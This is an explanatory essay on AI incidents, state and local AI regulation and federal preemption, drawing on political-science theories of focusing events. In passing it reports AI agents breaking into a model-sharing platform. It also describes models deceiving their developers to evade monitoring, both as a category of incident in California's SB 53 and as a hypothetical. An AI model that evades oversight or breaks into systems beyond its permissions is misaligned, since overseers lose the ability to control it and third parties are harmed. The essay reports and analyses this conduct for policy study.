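# AI accidents, state and local regulation, and the fight over federal preemption

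## What is an AI accident, and who in the United States can regulate AI?

An AI accident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system causes, or nearly causes, unintended harm. In the United States, a city, a state and Congress may each respond to one, and their responses can conflict. Suppose a driverless taxi stalls and blocks an ambulance, and the patient dies. The city council may want to ban such taxis from its narrow streets. The state legislature may want to require companies to report every failure of this kind. Congress may then pass a national law, and a few words in it can determine whether the state and city rules remain in force.

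According to a common account of American AI politics, AI first causes visible harm, then state and local governments pass rules, and then companies ask Congress to override those rules. How often events follow roughly this order depends partly on what counts as an accident. A broad definition includes thousands of events, while a narrow one includes hardly any.

### Incidents, accidents, near misses and misuse

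An AI incident is any event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does, whether or not anyone intended the harm. An accident is an incident in which nobody intended harm, such as when a drafting tool invents legal precedents and a lawyer files them in court. Misuse is an incident in which someone did, such as when a swindler clones a daughter's voice to get money from her father. Either kind is a near miss if the harm almost happened but didn't.

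Only a person's intention counts here. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in was an accident in this sense if no human wanted it.

Some cases have elements of both accident and misuse. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the rulebook for a public catalogue of AI harms, describes an attacker who manipulates a customer-support chatbot into handing over control of an account. The attacker meant harm, so this is misuse, but the company made an ordinary mistake by giving the chatbot so much authority. A legislator could reasonably target either. Intent is also hard to determine from news reports. In an older set of labels on the AI Incident Database, annotators labeled 72 incidents as accidents and 4 as deliberate or expected, and could not tell in 24. They were even less certain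 about harm, recording it in 41 cases, a near miss in 15, and no clear answer in 44.

There is no single accepted definition of an AI accident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus as of July 2025. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues write in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that the main disagreement is over whether harm must actually occur.

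If a factory robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, Atherton and McGregor count the event as a near harm, which is enough for an entry in the database. If the robot had detected the fault and shut itself down, they would usually leave the event out, because a built-in safeguard worked. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, would class the event the worker stopped as a "hazard" rather than an "incident". *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's definitions, under which an incident must lead to harm and a hazard is an event that could plausibly have done so.

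It is less clear whether a scientific journal publishing papers with AI-written introductions counts as an AI incident. AIAAIC, another public catalogue, lists it as one, but Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, judged that it does not meet the OECD's definition. They also found 905 entries in AIAAIC and 657 in the AI Incident Database on the same day in May 2024, so a reported total of AI incidents means little without knowing which database it came from.

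California's legislature drew yet another line in SB 53, its 2025 law on the most capable AI models. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, a developer must report a "critical safety incident", which covers four situations:

- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and death or injury results;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm;
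- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is hurt;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The last item requires no harm. A model tricking its developer's monitoring software during ordinary work, without hurting anyone, could be a reportable incident under California's law but only a hazard under the OECD's definitions. Yet California's definition is also far narrower than the others. A "catastrophic risk" involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. If police arrest the wrong man because of a bad face-recognition match, the AI Incident Database and the OECD can both record it, but SB 53 does not cover it.

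The counts differ with the definition. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* puts the number of incidents or hazards found in news reports at around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. California's emergency services office will not start publishing summaries of critical safety incidents until January 2027. The broad definition is more useful for studying politics, since legislators can react to a near miss or a scam as readily as to an accident. Its drawback is that the AI Incident Database records allegations and does not rule on every claim, so an entry there is weaker evidence than a regulator's finding.

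### States, cities and Congress

American states can regulate AI without federal permission because they hold the police power, the general power to govern for public health, safety and welfare. Congress has no such general power and must rely on the powers listed in the Constitution. The most useful one here is its power over commerce between the states, which easily covers software that companies sell nationwide.

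Cities have less power to regulate AI than states do. The Constitution does not mention cities, and a city has the powers that its state gives it. Many states grant "home rule", a broad authority over local affairs, but a state legislature can often take back authority over a particular subject. California's SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted on or after January 1, 2025 that specifically concerns how developers of the most capable models manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, therefore cannot add its own requirements on that subject. SB 53 would not override a rule on how the city's own departments use chatbots.

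When a valid federal law conflicts with a state or local one, the Constitution's Supremacy Clause requires courts to apply the federal law. Lawyers call this preemption. The clause gives Congress no new powers, as Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017) explains. A federal measure that exceeds Congress's powers does not preempt state or local law.

Courts decide what a federal law displaces by asking what Congress intended. They sometimes start by presuming that federal law leaves the states' police power alone unless Congress clearly meant otherwise. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for legislators, shows that the Supreme Court has used this presumption inconsistently, and that since 2016 lower courts have disagreed about whether it applies when a statute contains an explicit preemption clause. A state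 defending an AI law would therefore be unwise to rely on this presumption.

Preemption comes in three kinds.

*Express preemption* occurs when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. For example, in 1978 Congress barred states from making rules about airline "rates, routes, or services", so no state can cap the fare from Chicago to Denver.

*Field preemption* occurs when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts infer that states may not regulate it. Railway locomotives are one such field, so a state cannot require railways to add a safety device to them, even one that no federal rule mentions.

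*Conflict preemption* occurs when a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or when the state law interferes with what Congress was trying to do. In 1963 the Supreme Court gave a hypothetical example of the first situation. If federal rules banned the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil, and California banned those with less than 8%, no grower could lawfully sell an avocado in California. Judges have more discretion in the second situation. In 2000 the Court blocked a lawsuit claiming that a 1987 Honda should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint.

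The Honda case shows that a federal AI law could override state laws even if its preemption clause is too narrow to cover them. As Adkins and colleagues point out, the federal car-safety statute had an express preemption clause that did not cover lawsuits of this kind, but the Court found preemption anyway.

### One reporting rule under four kinds of federal law

Four more terms describe Congress's options. A federal *floor* is a national minimum that states may exceed. ChangeLab Solutions, a public-health law group, gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which lets states set stricter pollution standards than the federal ones but not looser ones. A federal *ceiling* is a national rule that states may not exceed. A *savings clause* is a passage in a federal law that expressly preserves certain state laws. A *moratorium*, in the AI debate, is a ban on making or enforcing state AI laws for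 a set time, with or without a federal rule in their place.

A state might require AI developers to report serious incidents within 24 hours, and Congress might then consider a national deadline of 72 hours.

| What Congress passes | The state's 24-hour rule | What a developer in that state owes |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours as a floor | Stands | A state report within 24 hours, a federal one within 72 |
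| 72 hours as a ceiling | Falls | A federal report within 72 hours |
| 72 hours as a ceiling, with a savings clause for existing state reporting laws | Stands, if the state passed it in time | A state report within 24 hours, a federal one within 72 |
| 72 hours, with a five-year moratorium on state AI laws | Has no force for five years | A federal report within 72 hours |
| A five-year moratorium and no federal deadline | Has no force for five years | Nothing until the five years are up |

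The bottom row may not be lawful as stated. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) note a Supreme Court ruling that Congress may not forbid states to legislate in a field without also creating a federal scheme that regulates the private companies involved. They add that Congress has usually supplied a replacement when preempting state law, which the moratorium the Senate rejected in July 2025 would not have done.

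Savings clauses differ in what they preserve. A guide by Duke University (2022) distinguishes clauses that disclaim preemption altogether from clauses that only preserve liability. Under the second kind, federal law could override the state's 24-hour reporting deadline but still allow lawsuits. Suppose a developer learns of a dangerous fault on Monday morning, the fault injures someone on Tuesday, and the developer files its federal report on Wednesday night, within the 72-hour federal deadline. The developer has obeyed federal law, but the injured person can still sue in state court over the failure to disclose the fault sooner.

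Congress might also set a 72-hour reporting deadline and say nothing about state laws, leaving judges to decide whether a state's 24-hour deadline survives. A developer could obey both laws by reporting within 24 hours, so the decision would depend on why Congress chose 72. If Congress meant 72 hours as a minimum standard, the state rule would stand. If it wanted to give engineers time to find out what had happened before filing, a court could find that the 24-hour rule obstructs that purpose and strike it down.

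The actual reporting deadlines are longer than the hypothetical one. California's SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adopt California's definition of such an incident but allow 72 hours. All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

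States can also defer to federal rules voluntarily. California and New York each let a state office designate a federal reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer that meets the designated standard also meets the state's reporting duty, though New York still requires a copy of the report. A federal 72-hour rule covering the same incidents could plausibly qualify in both states, which would give most developers a single deadline without Congress preempting state law.

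### Frontier AI and the national market

These three laws apply to *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators used computing power as an imperfect proxy. A model counts as frontier if its training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The California legislature evidently expected the computing threshold to become outdated, since from 2027 a state department must review the definitions every year and recommend changes.

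Frontier developers sell much the same product across the country for economic reasons. Fu and Phillips-Robins point to the very high upfront cost of research and data centers, the low cost of serving each customer after that, and the ease of building many products on one model. A separate model for Ohio would add expense without any benefit. Other uses of AI are less uniform. Self-driving cars and programs that screen mortgage applications, for example, operate in areas where states have long experience and local conditions differ.

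A developer could in principle switch a feature off in one state, but a rule about how it trains or tests a model before release is much harder to confine, because the model offered in every state comes from the same training run and has been through the same tests. New York's law reaches any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, which covers nearly any developer with customers there. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, concludes that California, New York and Illinois have together set a de facto national standard. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers put the three states' share of the American AI market at roughly 40%. That figure is rough and comes from interested parties, but even half that share would be a lot of customers for a developer to give up.

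Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for a federal rule is strongest for model development because of this national market. The market also gives a single large state unusual influence outside its borders, since a safety test that Illinois requires protects users in Idaho too.

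## When does an accident change policy?

AI incidents appear in the news every day, too often for any legislature to pass a law in response to each one. For about forty years, political scientists have studied why some disasters lead to new laws while others, just as bad, do not. Their research mostly covers earthquakes, oil spills, reactor accidents and school shootings, so their findings may not all apply to software.

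### Three streams and a window

The standard account comes from John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on American health and transportation policy and published *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* in 1984. Kingdon pictured policymaking as three streams that mostly flow separately. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem stream as the troubles that compete for officials' attention, the policy stream as proposed solutions, and the politics stream as the partisan make-up of government, the wishes of interest groups, and the national mood as elected officials perceive it.

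A new law becomes likely when somebody joins a problem, a proposed solution and favorable politics. Kingdon called the short period when this is possible a policy window, and the people who try to use it policy entrepreneurs. They often have a solution long before they have a problem to attach it to. For example, a state senator's bill on reporting AI failures might die in committee two years running. If a hospital's AI system then recommended a fatal dose, she could reintroduce the same bill the next week. The accident would give her a problem, but she would still need a majority willing to vote for the bill.

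The response to the September 11 attacks followed this pattern. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, points out that the political right had wanted many, perhaps most, of the USA Patriot Act's provisions for years. Congress passed the act within weeks of the attacks, more than a year before the commission that investigated them started work. If AI accidents work the same way, the AI bills that have already failed would be a better guide to the next law than the details of the next accident.

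Policy windows can also open slowly, as when unemployment or crime figures worsen. Kingdon doubted that a single event has much effect unless it is accompanied by something like an idea already in circulation or a similar event shortly before. His transportation interviewees mentioned aviation accidents only in 1979, after a midair collision over San Diego in late 1978 and a DC-10 crash in Chicago in 1979.

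### What makes an event a focusing event

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely. It covered disasters, but also symbols that catch on and the personal experiences of policymakers. In a 1997 book, *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland cut it down to something that researchers could measure. An event has to meet five conditions:

- It is sudden. An earthquake qualifies and a drought doesn't.
- It is relatively rare.
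- It does harm, or reveals that greater harm is possible. A near miss can therefore qualify.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community of interest.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

The last condition is hard for AI accidents to meet, because a developer may know about a failure for weeks before anyone else does. If the developer reports a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office, and the public first reads about it in a summary published much later, officials learn of it first and have time to settle on an explanation.

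An event that meets all five conditions is still only a *potential* focusing event. Birkland chose the word because nobody can judge an event's force until its effects appear, and he usually looked for those effects over the following two years. Very similar events can have very different effects. UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?* describes research by Amber Boydstun, a political scientist who wanted to know why George Floyd's death got far more press coverage than most other police killings of unarmed Black men. The case had a shocking video, but Boydstun saw nothing different in its underlying nature.

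Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026), in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, argue that Birkland's definition is too narrow because it would exclude the 2008 financial crisis, which Goldman Sachs saw coming well before the public did. They would count any sudden, rare episode that draws public attention to a problem and pushes it onto the agenda, including a corporate scandal. That definition partly assumes the result, since an event counts only if it got attention. Birkland's criteria can be checked on the day of the event, which makes them more useful for prediction. But few AI incidents would meet all five, so it seems better to treat them as features that add to an event's force than as requirements.

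### Birds on a beach and a reactor nobody could see into

Birkland tested these ideas in a 1998 article on congressional hearings about earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Testimony shows who turned up after a disaster and what they wanted. He scored each witness's tone as +1, 0 or −1 so he could compare hearings across subjects. An average near zero is hard to interpret, because a hearing full of neutral engineers and one split between activists and executives can have the same average.

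The politics of the four subjects differed, largely because different people were prepared to act when an event came. Scientists and engineers concerned with earthquakes were organized, and they used each one to argue for safer building and more research. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and attention went mainly to relief. Oil spills and nuclear power both set industry against its critics, but the two industries reacted to their worst American accidents in nearly opposite ways.

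When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the oil coated birds, sea mammals and rocky beaches in a place Americans thought of as pristine wilderness. Environmental groups testified more often afterwards and were more likely to name particular spills. Oil companies testified less often, and when they did, Birkland found, they talked about oil spills in general and avoided linking the problem to the *Exxon Valdez*. The spill ended a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

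In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost coolant and some of its fuel melted. Engineers had good reason to be alarmed, but there was no visible damage, and by all accounts nobody died. The nuclear industry was much readier to testify about its accident than the oil industry was about the *Exxon Valdez*. Nuclear representatives could present the partial meltdown as a success by arguing that the plant's layers of backup systems had worked.

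Visible harm with an obvious culprit seems to influence Congress more than expert alarm does. Two accidents can't establish this, particularly since nuclear politics was already bitterly polarized before 1979 and oil politics was less so. Still, the comparison suggests how an AI developer might handle a failure without victims. If a model deceives its developer's monitoring software and an engineer notices in time to prevent harm, specialists may regard this as very serious, but the company can truthfully reply that someone caught it.

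Culpepper and colleagues offer more direct evidence that a culprit matters, on a subject closer to AI. In 2023 they surveyed 3,986 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Some read an article about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had accessed private information on up to 87 million Facebook users. The others read a neutral article about a familiar retailer. The scandal article raised average support for regulating technology companies, measured on a five-point scale, by 0.32 points in the United States and 0.10 in Britain. Support also rose significantly in France and Germany. Across the four countries, the article raised how important people considered the issue personally by 0.44 points.

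The effect was about as large on the right as on the left. Among centrists and conservatives who read the article, the share strongly in favor of regulation rose from 36% in a survey before the experiment to 50% afterwards. The article seems to have worked mostly by making people angry, and it moved those with little prior anger at technology companies more (0.32 points) than those with a lot (0.13).

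This result supports the expectation that AI scandals will create support for regulation across party lines. But it measures opinions in a survey, where nobody had heard the companies' side and no legislator had to vote. Culpepper and colleagues acknowledge that the article also mentioned that Facebook had escaped legal liability, which may have angered readers as much as the original breach.

### Long quiet, sudden change, fading interest

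Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain why the size of a policy change often has little to do with the size of the event before it. In their theory of punctuated equilibrium, policy barely changes for long periods and then changes very fast. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* describes the slow periods as dominated by negative feedback and the fast ones by positive feedback. In negative feedback, a small circle of officials, committee members and companies handles complaints with minor adjustments, and the issue settles down again. In positive feedback, attention brings in newcomers, who find more to criticize, which brings more attention. Critics may also take the issue to a friendlier committee or level of government, a tactic called venue shopping.

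For years, nuclear power policy was controlled by a single joint committee of Congress and the Atomic Energy Commission, whose job included promoting the industry. By the mid-1970s, several committees were involved and a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulated the industry. Baumgartner and Jones concluded that civilian nuclear power was "for all practical purposes, dead" by 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident that many people blame for killing it.

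When an AI accident happens partway through a policy change, people can easily credit the accident with the whole change. The only way to avoid this mistake is to check whether policy was already changing before the accident.

Attention also runs out. Anthony Downs described how in 1972, using environmental concern as his example. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists his five stages:

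1. a "pre-problem" stage;
2. alarmed discovery, along with enthusiasm for solving the problem;
3. a realization of what significant progress would cost;
4. a gradual decline in public interest;
5. a "post-problem" stage.

In the first stage, as Cahn summarizes it, experts and advocates have recognized the problem but the public hasn't. In the last stage, the issue enters what Downs called "a twilight realm of lesser attention", though interest occasionally revives.

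Public attention can fade very quickly. A study summarized by Indiana CTSI, a medical research institute, found that Google searches for information rose when state governments announced their first local COVID-19 cases, then faded within two weeks. States were still announcing new measures, such as school closures, as searches fell. Many state legislatures meet for only part of the year, so an AI accident in July may be largely forgotten by the time legislators can vote on a bill about it.

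But brief public attention can be enough if a legislature acts before it fades. The 1985 study found that government organizations were most active during the peak of public concern or just after it. What they set up then can last after the concern has passed.

Both sides know that public alarm fades, so reformers push for action quickly, while defenders of existing rules need only wait until the pressure eases. Birkland gives the example of the National Rifle Association, which responds to school shootings by condemning both hasty action and "exploiting" a tragedy. An AI company that asks legislators to wait for a full investigation may well be right about the facts, but it also benefits from the delay.

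### When disasters don't lead to reform

In his original theory, Birkland assumed that a disaster draws attention to its causes, so policymakers learn what went wrong and fix it. In a 2019 conference draft, he called this account mechanistic and "at best incomplete". A disaster may add no new information about its causes, and more information doesn't necessarily reduce disagreement. He now expects the proposed explanations to multiply after a disaster, then decrease as political feasibility rules some out.

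The September 11 hijackers carried box cutters past airport checkpoints and got through cockpit doors that didn't lock. Congress dealt with both weaknesses, but the attacks also revived a wide range of older aviation security proposals that addressed other risks, including better bomb detectors and tighter controls on airport workers.

After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, people blamed guns, video games, lax parenting and underfunded schools. Congress responded with measures it could pass: harsher penalties for school shooters and money for school security. The Constitution limits how far Congress can regulate entertainment, local authorities run most schools, and the gun lobby had enough influence to block stricter gun laws. The response to an AI accident may therefore depend as much on which government has the power to act, and over what, as on the accident's cause.

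A bigger problem with this whole literature, as Birkland himself notes, is that scholars tend to choose subjects where disasters are common and policy has visibly changed. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, avoided this by studying 85 countries regardless of what had happened in them. They compared each country's floods, storms and other natural hazards in 2007–2011 with its later progress on 22 kinds of disaster policy, graded from 1 to 5. Neither the number nor the severity of these events was associated with improvement, and if anything the relationship was slightly negative.

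Sixty-three of the 85 countries reported better policies over the period. In any one of them, someone could have argued convincingly that a flood caused a later reform. The governments graded themselves, and a few years may be too short to capture slow reforms, but a study like this is a useful check on conclusions drawn from case studies.

Very severe disasters may even slow reform. In *Defocusing disasters?*, Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026) looked at climate policy after the windstorms that hit Western Europe in 1990. The storms cost Luxembourg about 3% of its GDP, and the share of its people seriously concerned about global warming rose by 30%. Yet Luxembourg was the only country in their comparison that did not pass climate laws more often afterwards. Their explanation is that rebuilding uses up the money and effort that prevention would need. They present the windstorms as an illustration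 of their model, not as proof of it.

I would not carry these two results straight over to AI, because storms have no manufacturer.

Galanis and colleagues cite Birkland's earlier finding that natural disasters lead to policy learning less reliably than man-made ones. Most AI accidents also leave nothing to rebuild, so the crowding-out effect would matter only for an accident large enough to damage the wider economy.

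### Slow disasters and tired audiences

COVID-19 took over the agenda even though it met only some of Birkland's criteria. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, found that the pandemic was rare and harmful but failed the other criteria, because it was not sudden or confined to one place, and officials knew about it before the public did.

To measure this, they counted mentions of new diseases in the *Congressional Record*, the official record of floor debate, and in the *New York Times* over 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020, then estimated how those counts changed with the number of cases of each disease. They report that an extra 1.7 million COVID-19 cases was associated with almost 70% more entries in the *Record* and over 300% more stories in the *Times*. Both figures are too low, because the paper reads the coefficients of its negative binomial regression as percentages when they are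 on a logarithmic scale. Converted properly, the coefficient of 0.706 means that entries roughly doubled, and 3.394 means about thirty times as many stories. Neither estimate deserves much weight, because the pandemic supplied only nine months of data, but there is little doubt that it dominated attention.

Attention depends on more than the number of cases, because even a few can be enough if people fear what might come next. In the same model, about eight additional human cases of avian flu in a quarter were associated with roughly 37% more entries in the *Record*.

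Congress passed eleven COVID-19 laws between March and the third quarter of 2020, including a $2 trillion relief program. DeLeo and colleagues found that these laws paid for testing, treatment and economic support, and that none aimed to prevent another pandemic. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats adoption as the formal selection of one policy idea from several competitors. All eleven laws count as successes by that standard, so counting adopted laws doesn't show whether any of them made a repeat less likely.

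The pandemic also led DeLeo and colleagues to drop the sharp distinction between sudden events and slowly worsening statistics. They now classify crises by how fast cases accumulate and how long the effects last. A crisis that builds quickly and then persists can open several policy windows in succession. This model may fit some AI harms better than that of a single disaster. Fraud using fake voices, for example, comes to public attention through a growing number of cases, without a clear starting date.

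It is unclear whether repeated accidents make policy change more or less likely. Kingdon thought that a second crash could make an apparent fluke look like a trend, and DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which accumulated experience created opportunities for policy change that single events did not. Birkland suspects that events may stop focusing attention once they become frequent. Both could be true if the first few accidents build pressure for change and later ones go unnoticed.

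*Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* reports that audiences have become harder to reach, though it doesn't attribute this to repetition. The study tracked Google searches for 18 hurricanes for a year each, six from before the COVID-19 pandemic, six from during it and six from after. Public attention fell significantly during the pandemic and stayed lower afterwards. The paper suggests that a flood of information and misinformation, together with political polarization, has weakened the power of any one event and of the stories told about it. Six storms per period is a small sample, and storms vary a great deal in strength. Searches also measure curiosity, which may not lead to legislation. But every prominent AI accident has happened in this more crowded environment, so comparisons with 1989 may overstate the chance that such an accident will change policy.

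### A checklist for AI incidents

The first six questions below can be answered within weeks of an incident, but the last three can take up to two years. An incident that scores well on the first six but leads to no policy change counts as evidence against the theory.

1. Did the news break suddenly, and did officials and the public hear it at about the same time?
2. Is the harm visible, with victims whom people can name or picture? If it was a near miss, how easily can a non-expert see what might have happened?
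3. Does the blame fall on a particular system and company, or can the company plausibly say that its safeguards worked?
4. Is the incident unusual, one of a small cluster, or the latest of many?
5. Had anyone already written a bill or rule that fits it? When did they first propose it, and why did it fail?
6. Does the government under pressure have the legal power to act, and will its legislature meet before interest fades?
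7. Who came forward afterwards? Look for reformers who name the incident in hearings and companies that avoid naming it.
8. What changed within two years? News coverage, hearings, bills and enacted laws are separate outcomes, and a law that compensates victims or punishes offenders may do little to prevent a repeat.
9. Would it have happened anyway? Check whether policy was already moving before the incident, and whether states with no such incident passed similar laws.

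## Why do states and cities act first, and why does industry then turn to Congress?

In the common account of American AI politics, accidents lead to state laws, and state laws lead to federal preemption. This account consists of five claims, and each needs its own test because any of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

| Claim | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| An accident raises attention | News coverage and hearings stay flat, or were already rising just as fast before it |
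| States or cities act before Congress | Congress passes the first law, or states with no accident act just as early |
| Their rules diverge | States copy each other so closely that one set of procedures satisfies them all |
| Divergence moves companies to seek a national rule | Companies ask for preemption before rules diverge, or reject a national rule as strict as the states' |
| Congress preempts | Congress passes nothing, or sets a floor that leaves state rules in force |

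If each step had a 70% chance of following the one before it, the full sequence would follow only about 17% of accidents. Congress could also preempt state AI laws that no accident had prompted, in which case the account would be right about preemption but wrong that an accident started the process.

### Why statehouses move before Congress

Congress enacts very few AI bills. In *GPS-Bench*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) counted 558 AI-related bills in the six Congresses since 2015, of which 14 (2.5%) became law. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* reports that 175 of the 1,116 state bills introduced between 2020 and 2025 (16%) became law. Khan, Akengin and colleagues, in *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, put the state rate at eight times the federal one. Most AI bills in Congress stall, and only 4.23% reach any terminal outcome, according to *From Proposals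 to Enactment*.

Party control partly explains why states act first. In January 2025, Republicans controlled 28 state legislatures, Democrats controlled 19, and only two were divided (Langehennig 2025, *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*). A party that holds both chambers and the governorship can pass a bill without the other party's votes, whereas most bills in the US Senate need 60 of 100 votes. But Khan and colleagues found that cross-party alignment was the decisive factor in whether a state AI bill became law, so one-party control probably matters less than it seems to.

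Short sessions may help too, because they force legislators to decide. Texas, Maryland and Georgia, which all have part-time legislatures, passed the most AI laws in the period UC Davis studied. The Texas legislature normally meets for 140 days every two years. New York and New Jersey have much longer sessions and introduced far more AI bills, but many of those are still pending. However, a bill that misses the deadline in a short session may have to wait a year or two.

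States can also act without passing new laws. In most states voters elect the attorney general, who can sue under consumer-protection laws that broadly ban unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company advertises a chatbot as safe for children when its own tests show otherwise, an attorney general can sue without an AI law. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that because these laws already cover many of the most pressing concerns about AI, such as fraud and discrimination, legislators should hesitate before adding AI-specific ones.

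Harm is often local, which gives cities a reason to act. If delivery robots keep blocking the wheelchair ramps in one neighborhood, its council member will hear about it often, while the state's US senators may never hear about it. But a company that dislikes a city's rules can appeal to the state. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) mentions a Tennessee law that stops local governments from banning self-driving vehicles. Companies that dislike state rules later appeal to Congress in the same way.

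None of these mechanisms requires an accident. Nevada passed the first state law on self-driving vehicles in 2011, and that law authorized them, so it is unlikely to have been a reaction to harm. Fu and Phillips-Robins suggest that states may also legislate to force Congress to act, or to strengthen their position in negotiations over a federal law. The threat of preemption could therefore produce more state laws. States did keep passing them during the preemption fight. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports over 100 new ones by July 1, 2026.

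### Shopping for a venue and for a subject

Both reformers and companies use venue shopping. Parents who can't get a hearing in Congress may go to their state legislature, and a company that loses there may go to Congress.

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff describe a related tactic they call subsystem shopping. A policy subsystem consists of the officials, interest groups and familiar arguments that have built up around a subject, such as insurance or policing. AI doesn't clearly belong to any one subsystem, so advocates can attach a bill to the subject where it has the best chance. A bill on software that scores criminal defendants, for instance, could be presented as a criminal justice bill or as a bill about how government uses technology.

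Idaho's legislature considered such a rule in 2019. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias, but opponents dismissed the bias as theoretical. Its Republican sponsor then dropped that requirement and argued for transparency alone, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously. The head of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, played a central role in drafting it. Bail insurers lose business when courts release defendants without bail.

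An earlier AI failure did influence the Idaho debate. A witness from the ACLU, a civil liberties group, described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions, and legislators who had opposed the bill became interested. But the bill concerned different software in a different part of government, and an industry had already helped write it. The incident helped win support for an existing solution, much as Kingdon's theory would predict.

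Jacobson and colleagues also studied three other measures:

- In 2019, Illinois required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. The bill had support from both parties, but when a 2021 amendment required some employers to report applicants' race, a block of Republicans voted against it.
- In 2021, Colorado regulated insurers' use of AI on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations opposed the bill or asked for major changes, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it.
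- In 2022, Colorado restricted facial recognition in policing and schools, with some Republican support. Six academics spoke or wrote in favor, and only two witnesses testified against, one of them from the facial recognition company Clearview AI.

Jacobson and colleagues do not trace any of the four measures to a sudden accident. But they examined only bills that became law, so their cases can't show why bills fail.

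They also surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. Of the 129 who took part, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties differed more on method, with 67% of Democrats preferring formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. The survey predates ChatGPT, and its respondents were only about 2% of the legislators contacted. They came from 44 states, which did not include California or Texas.

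AI developers were poorly organized in the statehouses during this period, though Jacobson and colleagues note that the developers' lobbying has since become more coordinated. Lobbying fifty legislatures is expensive, which gives companies a reason to prefer Congress even when the states all consider the same bill.

### Copying between states

Many state laws start as copies of other states' laws. Political scientists call this spread of policies between states policy diffusion. *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (2018) uses a logistic curve to forecast when a policy will become national. In this curve, a few states adopt the policy first, many more follow quickly, and then the number of adopting states levels off.

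The effect of accidents is harder to measure when states copy each other's laws. If a chatbot death leads one state to pass a law and a neighboring state copies it, both states end up with the law, and comparing them would make it seem that the death made no difference.

States that copy each other's bills don't always end up with similar laws. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* criticizes several states, including conservative ones like Texas and South Carolina, for pushing bills modeled on Colorado's broad 2024 law on AI in "consequential decisions" such as hiring and lending. But Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, and Texas narrowed its version to cover mainly intentional misuse and state agencies' own use of AI, as Fu and Phillips-Robins recount.

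Whether state rules diverge seems to depend on the subject, and laws on frontier models have converged more than some others. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers legislation up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding proposals failed, while more modest ones that match existing industry practice became law.

Researchers disagree about whether states copy their neighbors in particular. Parinandi and colleagues found that a neighboring state's adoption had no significant effect, while preliminary results from UC Davis found that it significantly predicts a state's own behavior. The difference may be due to timing, since Parinandi and colleagues' data end in 2022 and include only 27 enacted bills, probably too few to detect a modest effect.

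### Do incidents predict which states legislate?

Parinandi and colleagues used event history analysis, following each state year by year until it adopted its first AI law, to find which conditions were associated with adoption. States were less likely to adopt when unemployment or inflation was high, and somewhat more likely if they had a large economy or if Democrats controlled the whole state government. The model also included income, education, life expectancy, ideology, the Trump vote and the number of earlier AI bills, but no measure of AI incidents.

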